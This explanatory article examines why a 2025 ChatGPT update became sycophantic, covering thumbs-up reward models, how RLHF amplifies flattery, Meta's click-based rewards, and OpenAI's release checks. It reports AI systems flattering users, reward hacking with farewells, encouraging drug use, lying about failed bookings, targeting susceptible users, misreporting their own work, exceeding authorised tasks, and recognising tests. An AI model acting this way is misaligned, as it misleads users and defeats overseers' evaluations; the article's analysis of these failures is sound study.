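People who follow the field closely gave OpenAI credit for the May post. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training models with human feedback, calls it "unusually candid" and adds in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's own measures. Lowe, who had been criticising the company, said he was glad it had written the account. Willison's comparison with an outage report is fair in terms of openness. But engineers who write up an outage can often show that the fault goes away when they remove the suspected cause. OpenAI described no such demonstration, and its return to the March version undid every change at once.

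OpenAI and its critics disagreed more about the thumbs data itself. In both posts, OpenAI treated user feedback as useful information that it had handled badly. On Reddit, according to Georgetown Law, the company said it "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated the feedback. If that is right, OpenAI can keep the thumbs signal and give it less weight, or combine it more carefully with other rewards. Lowe thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. Shear objected to any reward that comes from users. He argued that a model that learns to cheat on a mathematics test gives invalid answers, while one that learns to cheat on user metrics will try to manipulate people.

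OpenAI's best argument for keeping the data is that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That might justify using thumbs-down clicks as warnings while ignoring thumbs-up clicks. The warnings would be imperfect, since a café owner who resents hearing that her sum is wrong can click thumbs-down on the only answer that helped her. The March version's flattery suggests that sycophancy can arise without the thumbs signal, and that removing the signal would not be a complete fix. If the Journal is right about head-to-head training, the flattery also gives Shear's broader objection some support.

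Other commentators put more emphasis on the decision to release the model than on the reward. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers who had doubts. Adler welcomed OpenAI's plain admission that it had not tested for sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, he wrote that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and so did not know that the model was going against its goals, and he asked what those tests would have shown. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, called the episode "far from just being a training methodology problem" and connected it to wider changes in the field.

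These readings are compatible with OpenAI's causal account. Training made the model sycophantic, and a different decision before launch could have kept it from the public. But almost all the commitments in the May post concern the launch decision. OpenAI promised better evaluations, more hands-on testing, an optional early trial for users and fuller announcements. It did not say what it would do with the thumbs signal. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Altman was still asking staff in December 2025 to make "better use of user signals".

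### What OpenAI has not published

An outsider who wanted to check the May explanation would need several things that OpenAI has kept to itself:

- the weight of each reward signal before and after the update
- what the primary reward signal was, including who or what produced its judgements
- how OpenAI turned thumbs clicks into a score, and how it treated the many answers that nobody rated
- a measurement of sycophancy in the March version and in the April update
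- the results of removing one change at a time

The last of these, which engineers call an ablation, would best distinguish the explanations. Engineers would train the April update again without the thumbs signal, then without the memory change, then without the fresher data, and measure sycophancy in each version. If sycophancy fell to the March level only when they removed the thumbs signal, the Times would be right that one ingredient caused the problem. If it fell to that level when they removed any one of the three, OpenAI would be right that the changes caused the problem in combination. If it stayed high every time, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in one of the changes that OpenAI referred to only as "among others".

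Retraining a model several times takes money and staff time, and OpenAI published its May post only five days after deciding to withdraw the update, so it had good reason to call its assessment "early." But its engineers had already built many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. If any of those lacked the thumbs signal, testing the stored models for sycophancy would have shown how much difference the signal made.

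## How can a reward made from thumbs-up ratings teach a model to flatter?

OpenAI has not published its method for scoring thumbs clicks, but Meta has described building similar rewards twice, once for its Meta AI assistant and once for the role-play characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Although neither project used ChatGPT's data, both show in detail how a click becomes a score and what that score can end up rewarding.

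### From a click to a score

Nearly everyone who reads an answer moves on without rating it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI assistant's messages received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by holding a finger on the message. They built their reward from these hearts, not from thumbs-up ratings. People tended to give hearts in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, often to end a conversation warmly. OpenAI has not said how often ChatGPT's users click thumbs-up, or what they are discussing when they do. If clicks are about as rare there, the signal reflects a small and unusual part of what people use ChatGPT for.

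The company then trains a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a user is to click, given the conversation and the answer:

$$p = P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid \text{conversation, answer})$$

For their version, Han and colleagues collected a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's response, and a label of 1 if the user gave a heart or 0 if not. Because hearts were so rare, the team raised their share of the examples to 10%. Training adjusts the classifier to make this quantity small:

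$$L = -\left[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\right]$$

*s* is the label. When a user clicked, *L* is about 0.1 if the classifier had predicted a 90% chance of a click, and about 2.3 if it had predicted 10%. The classifier therefore learns to give high scores to text that resembles the answers people clicked on. A label of 0 doesn't by itself show that the user disliked the answer, since they may have liked it and closed the app without clicking.

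The company then combines the classifier's score with its other rewards. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. Finally, reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more common.

### What a click leaves out

In a made-up example, 1,000 people with the café owner's faulty sum receive the candid answer and another 1,000 receive the flattering one. Forty people click thumbs-up on the candid answer because it saved them from a mistake. Sixty click thumbs-up on the flattering answer, ten because it included a useful tip about suppliers and fifty because it made them feel good. The classifier receives only the click rates, 4% and 6%, so it learns to score the flattering answer higher. That score correctly predicts which answer gets more clicks. A million more clicks would make the two percentages more precise but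 wouldn't show why anyone clicked.

The clicks on sound plans don't help either. When the café owner's sum is right, the accurate answer is also the agreeable one, so a thumbs-up rewards both accuracy and agreement. If 900 users in 1,000 have sound plans, their clicks fit a preference for accuracy or for agreement equally well. Only clicks on the 100 unsound plans can show which one users prefer, and there the flattering answer may well get more clicks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same problem about datasets of comparisons. If most of the claims are valid, the data can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward.

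Meta's heart classifier had this weakness. It often gave its highest scores to warm, empathetic language and to farewells, but it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. Users did give hearts to factual answers when they thought the answers were correct, but the café owner, who thinks that 200 times $4 is $8,000, would also think a model was correct if it agreed with her. The classifier also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

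### How training multiplies a small preference

A reward that leans slightly towards flattery need not produce a model that flatters slightly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the usual form of this training (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Developers push the model to earn more reward, but penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward *r*, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

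$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\beta r}$$

The number β sets how hard training pushes. For a choice between candid and flattering answers, the rescaling cancels out:

$$\text{new odds of candour} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{candid}} - r_{\text{flattering}})}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model gives candid answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 20%, so the old odds of candour are 4 to 1. Let β be 10, which is the same as dividing the difference in reward by 0.1. If the reward favours candour by a margin of 0.5, the new odds are 4 × e⁵, or about 594 to 1, and flattery falls to about 0.2% of answers. Now suppose engineers are considering three changes, each of which cuts the margin by 0.2.

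| Changes made | Margin for candour | Odds, candid to flattering | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 594 to 1 | 0.2% |
| Any one | 0.3 | 80 to 1 | 1.2% |
| Any two | 0.1 | 11 to 1 | 8% |
| All three | −0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |

Each change multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.4. If 0.2% of answers are flattering to begin with, a change adds one more per hundred, which an engineer might overlook or accept in exchange for better coding. If 8% are flattering, the same change adds 32 per hundred. Training with two changes still leaves the model less flattering than it was at the outset, but training with all three doubles the flattery. OpenAI's explanation of the April update fits this pattern, though nobody outside the company knows the real margins.

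Once the margin favours flattery, training harder makes the model flatter more. If β were 20 instead of 10, the 40% in the last row would become 65%.

Training can also increase flattery when flattering answers earn a lower average reward than candid ones. Suppose that every candid answer scores 0.5. Nine in ten flattering answers score 0.2, but one in ten contains a phrase that the classifier overrates and scores 1.0, so the average flattering answer scores 0.28. With gentle training, at β = 1, flattery falls from 20% to 17% of answers. With stronger training, at β = 10, it rises to 79%, and almost all of those flattering answers contain the overrated phrase. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen, because stronger training puts more and more weight on the few highest-scoring answers.

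The result also depends on how often the model flattered to begin with. If it had originally flattered once in 1,000 answers instead of once in five, all three changes together would have left the rate below 0.3%. Shapira and colleagues point out more generally that training has little to amplify when a model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes.

The formula describes an ideal result that real training only approximates. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with false claims, and that a model's behaviour moved in the direction the gap predicted. They also worked out the smallest correction to the reward that would stop sycophancy from increasing, a penalty on agreement similar to the sycophancy penalty that Papadatos and Freedman tested on feedback about poems. But Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy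 as agreement with a false claim, so a developer who wanted to apply their penalty precisely would need to know when the user is wrong, which a thumbs click does not show.

### Do people's ratings lean towards agreement?

Training amplifies a bias in the reward, so thumbs-up ratings would teach a model to flatter only if people's ratings favoured flattery. Most research on whether they do uses comparisons between answers, not thumbs ratings of single answers.

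In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had built for Claude 2. When they gave it pairs of responses to people who held common misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic response to a basic truthful one 95% of the time. Crowdworkers choosing between sycophantic responses and truthful ones written to be helpful tended to prefer the truthful ones, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the crowdworkers and the preference model judged different truthful responses. The crowdworkers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, whereas a ChatGPT user who rates an answer about her own mistaken belief has more reason to dislike a correction.

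Later work found that raters' preference for agreement depends on the kind of agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy* dealt with facts, whereas *ELEPHANT* looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to avoid recommending direct action. The raters thus rewarded a gentle manner, but there was no sign that they rewarded leaving a mistaken premise unchallenged.

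People may like some parts of sycophancy and dislike others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating a chatbot's sycophancy, developed over four studies. Of its three components, excitement was associated with favourable views of the chatbot, but obsequiousness was not. A reward built from thumbs-up ratings could therefore encourage eager praise and discourage grovelling, which would make the flattery harder to notice.

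Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a modest overall preference for agreeable answers in three datasets. When the user made a valid factual claim, where agreeing is harmless, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. On high-stakes claims, the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena was 16.3 points, twice its level on low-stakes claims, but in HH-RLHF it was only 2.9 points, compared with 12.5 on low-stakes claims. Raters also preferred agreeable answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

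Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data "weaken the simple causal story" in which people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. This is the strongest evidence against a general lean, but it does not rule out the problem for ChatGPT. Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own questions, is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons, and its users strongly preferred agreeable answers when they made invalid moral or personal claims. The study also did not train a model on the labels, so it did not test how far training would amplify the lean.

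The closest published evidence on thumbs ratings comes from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they might lead people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. In one pattern, the assistant validated stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline.

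That result suggests that at least some people reward answers that may harm them. But the researchers compared different conversations, not two answers to the same message. Someone who wants confirmation may readily give a thumbs-up whatever the chatbot writes, and a more careful answer might have earned one too. The researchers also acknowledge that people may want to defer to an assistant. The bias isn't limited to thumbs-up ratings. In a separate test on invented prompts, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher.

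*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that developers may not be able to remove sycophancy by deleting a few bad examples from the training data. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Sycophancy grew with the number of pairs, at roughly the same rate as the model learned the preferences in general. It took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level that the full dataset produced, so over 70% of the data could be removed without reducing sycophancy. The researchers conclude that the signal is spread thinly through the data and that simple filtering would not remove it. However, they chose their subsets at random, which is a weaker test than finding and deleting the pairs that reward agreement.

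### Training Meta's assistant on hearts

Han and colleagues then tested their heart reward on real users. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and gave each version at least a million user prompts in an A/B test.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
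| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward increased the number of hearts people gave by 28%, but hearts were so rare that this was a rise from only about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Meanwhile, the helpfulness score of the average response fell by 16%, and safety scores also fell. Most of the visible change was in personality. The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although its answers were about the same length. The largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, uses where a candid answer is most likely to disappoint someone.

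The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing more of what the score should measure. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart. People were probably marking the end of a conversation that had gone well, and the last message happened to be a farewell. The classifier could not distinguish a satisfying conversation from its closing line, so the model learned to produce closing lines. When a user typed gibberish several times to the version trained at a weight of 0.3, the model said goodbye each time.

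Some evidence also supports using clicks as a signal. New users whose share of thumbs-up on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of being active in their second week. The same increase was associated with 7% lower odds for thumbs-down and 8% higher odds for hearts. Across ten earlier model versions, the classifier's scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues considered the 0.1 weight a healthy balance and saw no obvious reward hacking at that level, even though the rate of goodbyes had nearly tripled.

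But return visits can reflect flattery as well as usefulness, and Han and colleagues warn against using the heart score alone because it mainly captures positive tone. Their experiment shows that a reward built from clicks can make an assistant warmer and less helpful. They did not measure sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the assistant also became more willing to confirm a wrong sum.

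### Why Meta kept thumbs scores out of reinforcement learning

The other Meta project did use thumbs reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in social chats. The main reward came from a preference model trained on paid annotators' comparisons. The team also built smaller classifiers that each predicted one thing a user might do, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or writing a comment.

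The thumbs-up classifier used the same type of loss as the heart classifier. It started from a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters and received the character's instructions, the conversation so far and the response. The label was 1 if the user had reacted with a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. In a small study, the classifier ranked versions of the chat model much as the preference model did. The team still decided it was unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

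- Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and clicked on the final, concrete answer. The classifier therefore preferred long answers to questions.
- Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where "thank you", "have a good night" and similar flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests. The classifier could predict clicks by recognising the type of conversation without judging the answer.
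- The classifier relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Asking the café owner how she had arrived at $8,000 would give her a chance to find the mistake. But because of the bias against clarifying questions, a model that asked would score lower than one that went straight to a launch plan.

The type of conversation and the user's earlier mood are less likely to teach flattery by themselves. They add about the same amount to the score of every possible answer to a given message, and equal additions cancel out in Shapira and colleagues' formula. These biases can still make a classifier look accurate when it measures little of the quality of answers. The habits of clicking on final answers and farewells are more dangerous, because a model can produce either one.

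Nie and colleagues compare the bias towards the ends of conversations with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The comparison is plausible, but OpenAI did not mention any such bias in its users' clicks, and wishing someone a good night is very different from praising them for stopping their medication. Nie and colleagues also did not publish measurements of the four biases, so it is hard to tell which had the largest effect.

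They still used the thumbs scores to help rank candidates in rejection sampling, where existing models write several responses to a real user's message, a reward picks the best one, and the chat model trains on the winners. Rejection sampling limits the damage from a flawed score, because the score can choose only among responses that existing models already write. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model keeps changing in response to the score and can drift towards odd responses that the classifier overrates.

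The failure of version 12 in the same project was not a failure of thumbs data, though it is easy to mistake for one. On users' conversations, the team's reward model preferred version 12's responses 70.7% of the time over those of the previous version. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testing, version 12 scored only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement depth, which measures how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9%, and engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, barely changed. Emoji use had also spiked.

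Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against the reward model, which pushed the chat model towards responses the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. They cite version 12 as one reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning, but its win rates are for a reward model in general and are not evidence against the thumbs classifier. The same problem could occur with any learned reward, including one based on careful comparisons by paid annotators.

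Evidence from role-play characters applies only partly to ChatGPT. Meta wanted the characters to be engaging and measured success by how much people used them. An assistant has to do arithmetic correctly, and its developer can give weight to rewards for correct answers. The pattern in when users click probably applies better, since users of Meta's assistant also gave hearts while saying goodbye.

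### Training on simulated users

Nobody has published an experiment that trained an assistant only on real people's thumbs clicks and then looked for manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which appeared about five months before the April update, came closest, but its users were simulated. The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3. In each round, it talked to users simulated by another language model, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, treating these as thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their training method can learn from single rated answers, so it suits thumbs data, which doesn't pair a preferred answer with a rejected one.

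The experiments covered four situations. In one, people told the chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings when it supported them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. In the other two, people asked for advice about a risky decision or asked questions about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the dangers of risky choices and agreeing with extreme political opinions. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

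In the drug scenario, the researchers then made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Shapira and colleagues' formula helps to explain how this can happen, because it applies to each conversation separately. In the example with invented margins, if the reward favoured flattery by 0.1 for 2% of users and candour by 0.5 for the rest, the model would flatter the first group in 40% of its answers to them and everyone else in 0.2%. Averaged over all users, about 1% of answers would be flattery, roughly the same as after a single harmless-looking change.

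Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data did little in the drug scenario, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about the error and began to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

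The study's main weakness is that the researchers chose how the simulated users would react. They picked situations in which they expected user feedback to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that the simulation of risky decisions was unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users like these would be enough to teach a model this behaviour. The thumbs-up ratings in *Who's in Charge?* make it more plausible that such a minority exists, but they do not show how large it is.

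The later experiment by Han and colleagues had real users, and its results were much milder. The assistant became bubbly and said goodbye too often, but they did not report any lying or manipulation. Part of the difference may be that they kept strong rewards for helpfulness and safety alongside the hearts, as OpenAI did with its own mixture of signals. Their results are reassuring about the typical user, but they provide little evidence about the 2%, because Han and colleagues reported average scores and types of use and did not check whether the model treated a susceptible minority differently.

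### Flattery without any clicks

Replacing users' clicks with an automated judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rewards from a judge that graded answers against written criteria. They had another model write criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony still rewarded an answer for avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite values and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The effect was small, and the researchers had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. Of another 20 values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and some reduced it.

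Information about the user can also bring out sycophancy without further training. In tests of 14 models, adding a paragraph about the user just before their question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, and 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. A paragraph about someone else had little effect. The people were fictional, and the researchers designed the questions to invite agreement, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. But they fit OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse.

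The conversations that developers use in training are another possible source of flattery. Nie and colleagues tried to stop their characters from overusing emoji by removing all emoji from the text that the reward model scored. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Similarly, if a company trains its next model on conversations in which the current one praises everybody, the new model could learn to flatter even if the reward doesn't favour it.

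## Why did the checks before release not stop the update, and what has changed in them?

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the April update before release. Three produced no results that stopped it, and the company overruled the doubts raised in the fourth. None included a specific test for sycophancy.

### What each check measured

Engineers had built many candidate versions, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept only the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. HH was among them, so it must have done well on the offline evaluations. OpenAI wrote that the ones testing behaviour in particular "generally looked good", but it did not publish the questions or the scores. A fixed set of questions catches only the faults its writers had in mind. If a grader marked business advice for clarity and usefulness, a fluent reply that called the café plan brilliant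 could score well without correcting the $8,000.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and neither the café owner nor a person who announces that they have stopped their medication means any harm. OpenAI also tested how its models answered in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health, which is closer to these cases. It used its tests for deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) more to track progress than to block a launch. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT and the way it mirrors its users, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

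The third check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Experienced model designers talk at length with a new model and judge whether it feels helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec. The check is meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss, and it partly worked with HH, because some testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But according to OpenAI, no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

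According to the Times, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. If the Times is right, the team had identified the fault but lacked the authority to stop the launch, whereas in OpenAI's version the testers sensed a fault without identifying it. Both versions could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal report. OpenAI itself says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

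Four employees told the Times that users in the A/B test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI lists the vibe check before the A/B test, but the Times describes it as a further check after the test. If the Times has the order right, the testers objected to a version that users had already preferred in the A/B test.

OpenAI had good reason to test for sycophancy. Its Model Spec at the time warned that sycophancy "erodes trust", as Fortune pointed out during the rollback. According to the Times, a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was still developing its own evaluations.

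Using a published test would have made OpenAI more likely to catch HH, but it might still have missed it. A model that praised every poem extravagantly would pass the poem test that Papadatos and Freedman used, because its feedback would not change with the user's opinion. Standard sycophancy tests also often missed the manipulation that Williams and colleagues trained into their models. To catch a version that told ordinary people they were geniuses, OpenAI would have needed to test for inflated praise as well as false agreement.

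### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to choose whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags" of its testers, and that it launched the update because the users who had tried the model gave positive signals. The Times wrote more bluntly that "performance metrics won out over vibes". Neither OpenAI nor the Times says who made the final decision, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

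There is a reasonable case for going ahead. A few designers may dislike a manner that millions of people enjoy, and letting them veto any version would impose their taste on everyone else. A tester's remark that a candidate feels off also carries little information if testers say so about most updates. OpenAI has not published how often they do.

The case against releasing HH is stronger. The offline and safety evaluations had no specific measure of sycophancy, so good scores on them were weak evidence about it. The remaining evidence was the A/B test, which favored release, and the testers' doubts, which didn't. Releasing HH was also riskier than holding it back for a proper look, because release changed the default model for ChatGPT's users, while waiting would have delayed some gains in coding and science.

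The A/B result made the update look like a commercial success as well as a better assistant, because the new version brought people back daily. Turley told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was "controversial at the time" among staff used to judging work by its research value.

### Why more clicks could not reveal the problem

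In a hypothetical A/B test, the old model writes 100,000 fairly candid replies and the new one writes 100,000 flattering ones. Users click thumbs-up on 3.0% of the candid replies and 3.6% of the flattering ones, a 20% gain. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.08 points. An analyst would correctly conclude that users click thumbs-up more often on the new model's replies.

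The trouble is that the gain has two possible ingredients:

$$\Delta\,\text{clicks} = \Delta\,\text{from better help} + \Delta\,\text{from flattery}$$

A gain of 0.6 points could come entirely from better help, or it could combine a 0.9-point gain from flattery with a 0.3-point loss from worse help. The test can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the total. Since training on the thumbs signal had rewarded the model for replies that earn thumbs-ups, a rise in thumbs-ups showed that the training had worked, but not whether thumbs-ups were a good thing to train for.

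Side-by-side choices and return visits both come from the user the model is flattering, so they are not independent evidence. The café owner who clicks thumbs-up because ChatGPT praised her plan may well come back the next day to discuss the menu. A short test would end long before she opened the café and learned that her calculation was wrong.

People in an A/B test also can't see one another's conversations, so someone whom ChatGPT congratulates on unusual self-awareness can't tell that it is saying the same to other people. Once the update was public, people posted their screenshots in the same places and the pattern became obvious. That may partly explain why the A/B testers liked HH while, in the Times's words, OpenAI's "most vocal users hated it". The vocal users may also have had different tastes.

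Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose that a new version encourages the delusions or risky plans of 2% of users, who then give a thumbs-up to 6% of replies instead of 3%. If nothing changes for anyone else, the overall thumbs-up rate rises from 3.00% to 3.06%, so the harm appears in the results as a slight improvement. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

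### What an independent check would need

An independent check has to judge answers by something other than the user's approval. For the café plan, that could be a program that calculates that 200 times $4 is $800. For a poem, it could be a critic who doesn't know what the writer hopes to hear. In the experiment on Meta's assistant, a separate helpfulness score showed that the assistant had become less helpful while earning more hearts.

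The choice of test questions matters as much as the grader. In most of them, the true answer should differ from what the user wants to hear, because an honest model and a flattering one would both agree with a sound plan. The set still needs some sound plans, or a model could pass by contradicting everyone. Since memory sometimes made the flattery worse, a good set would also include long conversations and users who have chatted with the model before.

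The developer then has to keep the check's score out of training. A model rewarded by a grader can learn what that grader misses, which makes a high score weaker evidence of good behavior. Finally, before seeing the results, the developer needs to decide what score would stop a launch. Otherwise, a bad score becomes another factor to weigh against a rise in daily users.

### Promise one: behaviour as grounds to block a launch

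In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It also promised to block releases based on testers' judgement if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

The pressure to raise usage continued after that. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

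The following month OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, although it reported that the model scored slightly worse than the October version on its offline test of conversations about mental health. The model still scored better than the August version. The test uses very long conversations that OpenAI has seeded with bad replies from older models, so a small decline may make little difference in ordinary use. But the release shows that a worse behavioural score does not automatically block a launch.

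OpenAI later made its procedure stricter. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, it described a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that came before even its own staff could use the model. OpenAI introduced this process, along with tighter isolation and monitoring, out of concern that such models might take harmful actions in computer systems. That is a very different problem from sycophancy, but the process does allow a test of behaviour to block a model's use.

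The best evidence that OpenAI has kept the promise is its treatment of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved at finishing complex work and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

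OpenAI faced a similar choice with HH and GPT-6.1 Astra. Each did better than its predecessor on something the company wanted but had a fault in how it treated users. OpenAI released HH and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But its own tests had measured GPT-6.1 Astra's fault, so nobody had to weigh a colleague's unease against good metrics. OpenAI has not yet shown that it will keep the harder part of its promise, to block a model that testers dislike even when every metric looks good. It also made the GPT-6.1 Astra decision under unusual scrutiny, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

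Nearly two months later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI rated the new model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work (quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI evidently accepts some decline on honesty, but it has not published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much.

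OpenAI's card also recorded more signs of "evaluation awareness", the ability to recognise when it is being tested, in GPT-6.2 Astra. This could undermine any check before release, including one for sycophancy, because a model might answer candidly when a question looks like a test and flatter people the rest of the time.

### Promise two: tests for sycophancy

OpenAI kept this promise within about three months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reported two measurements of sycophancy, and GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on both. The first was an offline evaluation on fixed messages that resembled real traffic and could prompt a bad reply. For the second, OpenAI used early A/B tests in a new way, taking a random sample of the replies that users received and measuring how many were sycophantic. This addresses the weakness of the April test, because a flattering reply counts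 against the model even if the user liked it.

These measurements may not be independent of GPT-5's training, because OpenAI also scored the model's responses for sycophancy during training and used that score as a reward. The card does not state whether the later tests used the same grader or the same definition of sycophancy. If they did, some of the improvement could come from GPT-5 learning what the grader overlooks. Even then, rewarding the model with a grader that looks for flattery would be better than rewarding it with ratings from users who enjoy flattery, as in the April 2025 update.

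In November 2025, OpenAI expanded its standard safety evaluations before release to cover emotional reliance and conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, according to the GPT-5.1 system card. When HH, the April update, came out, OpenAI was studying emotional reliance only in research.

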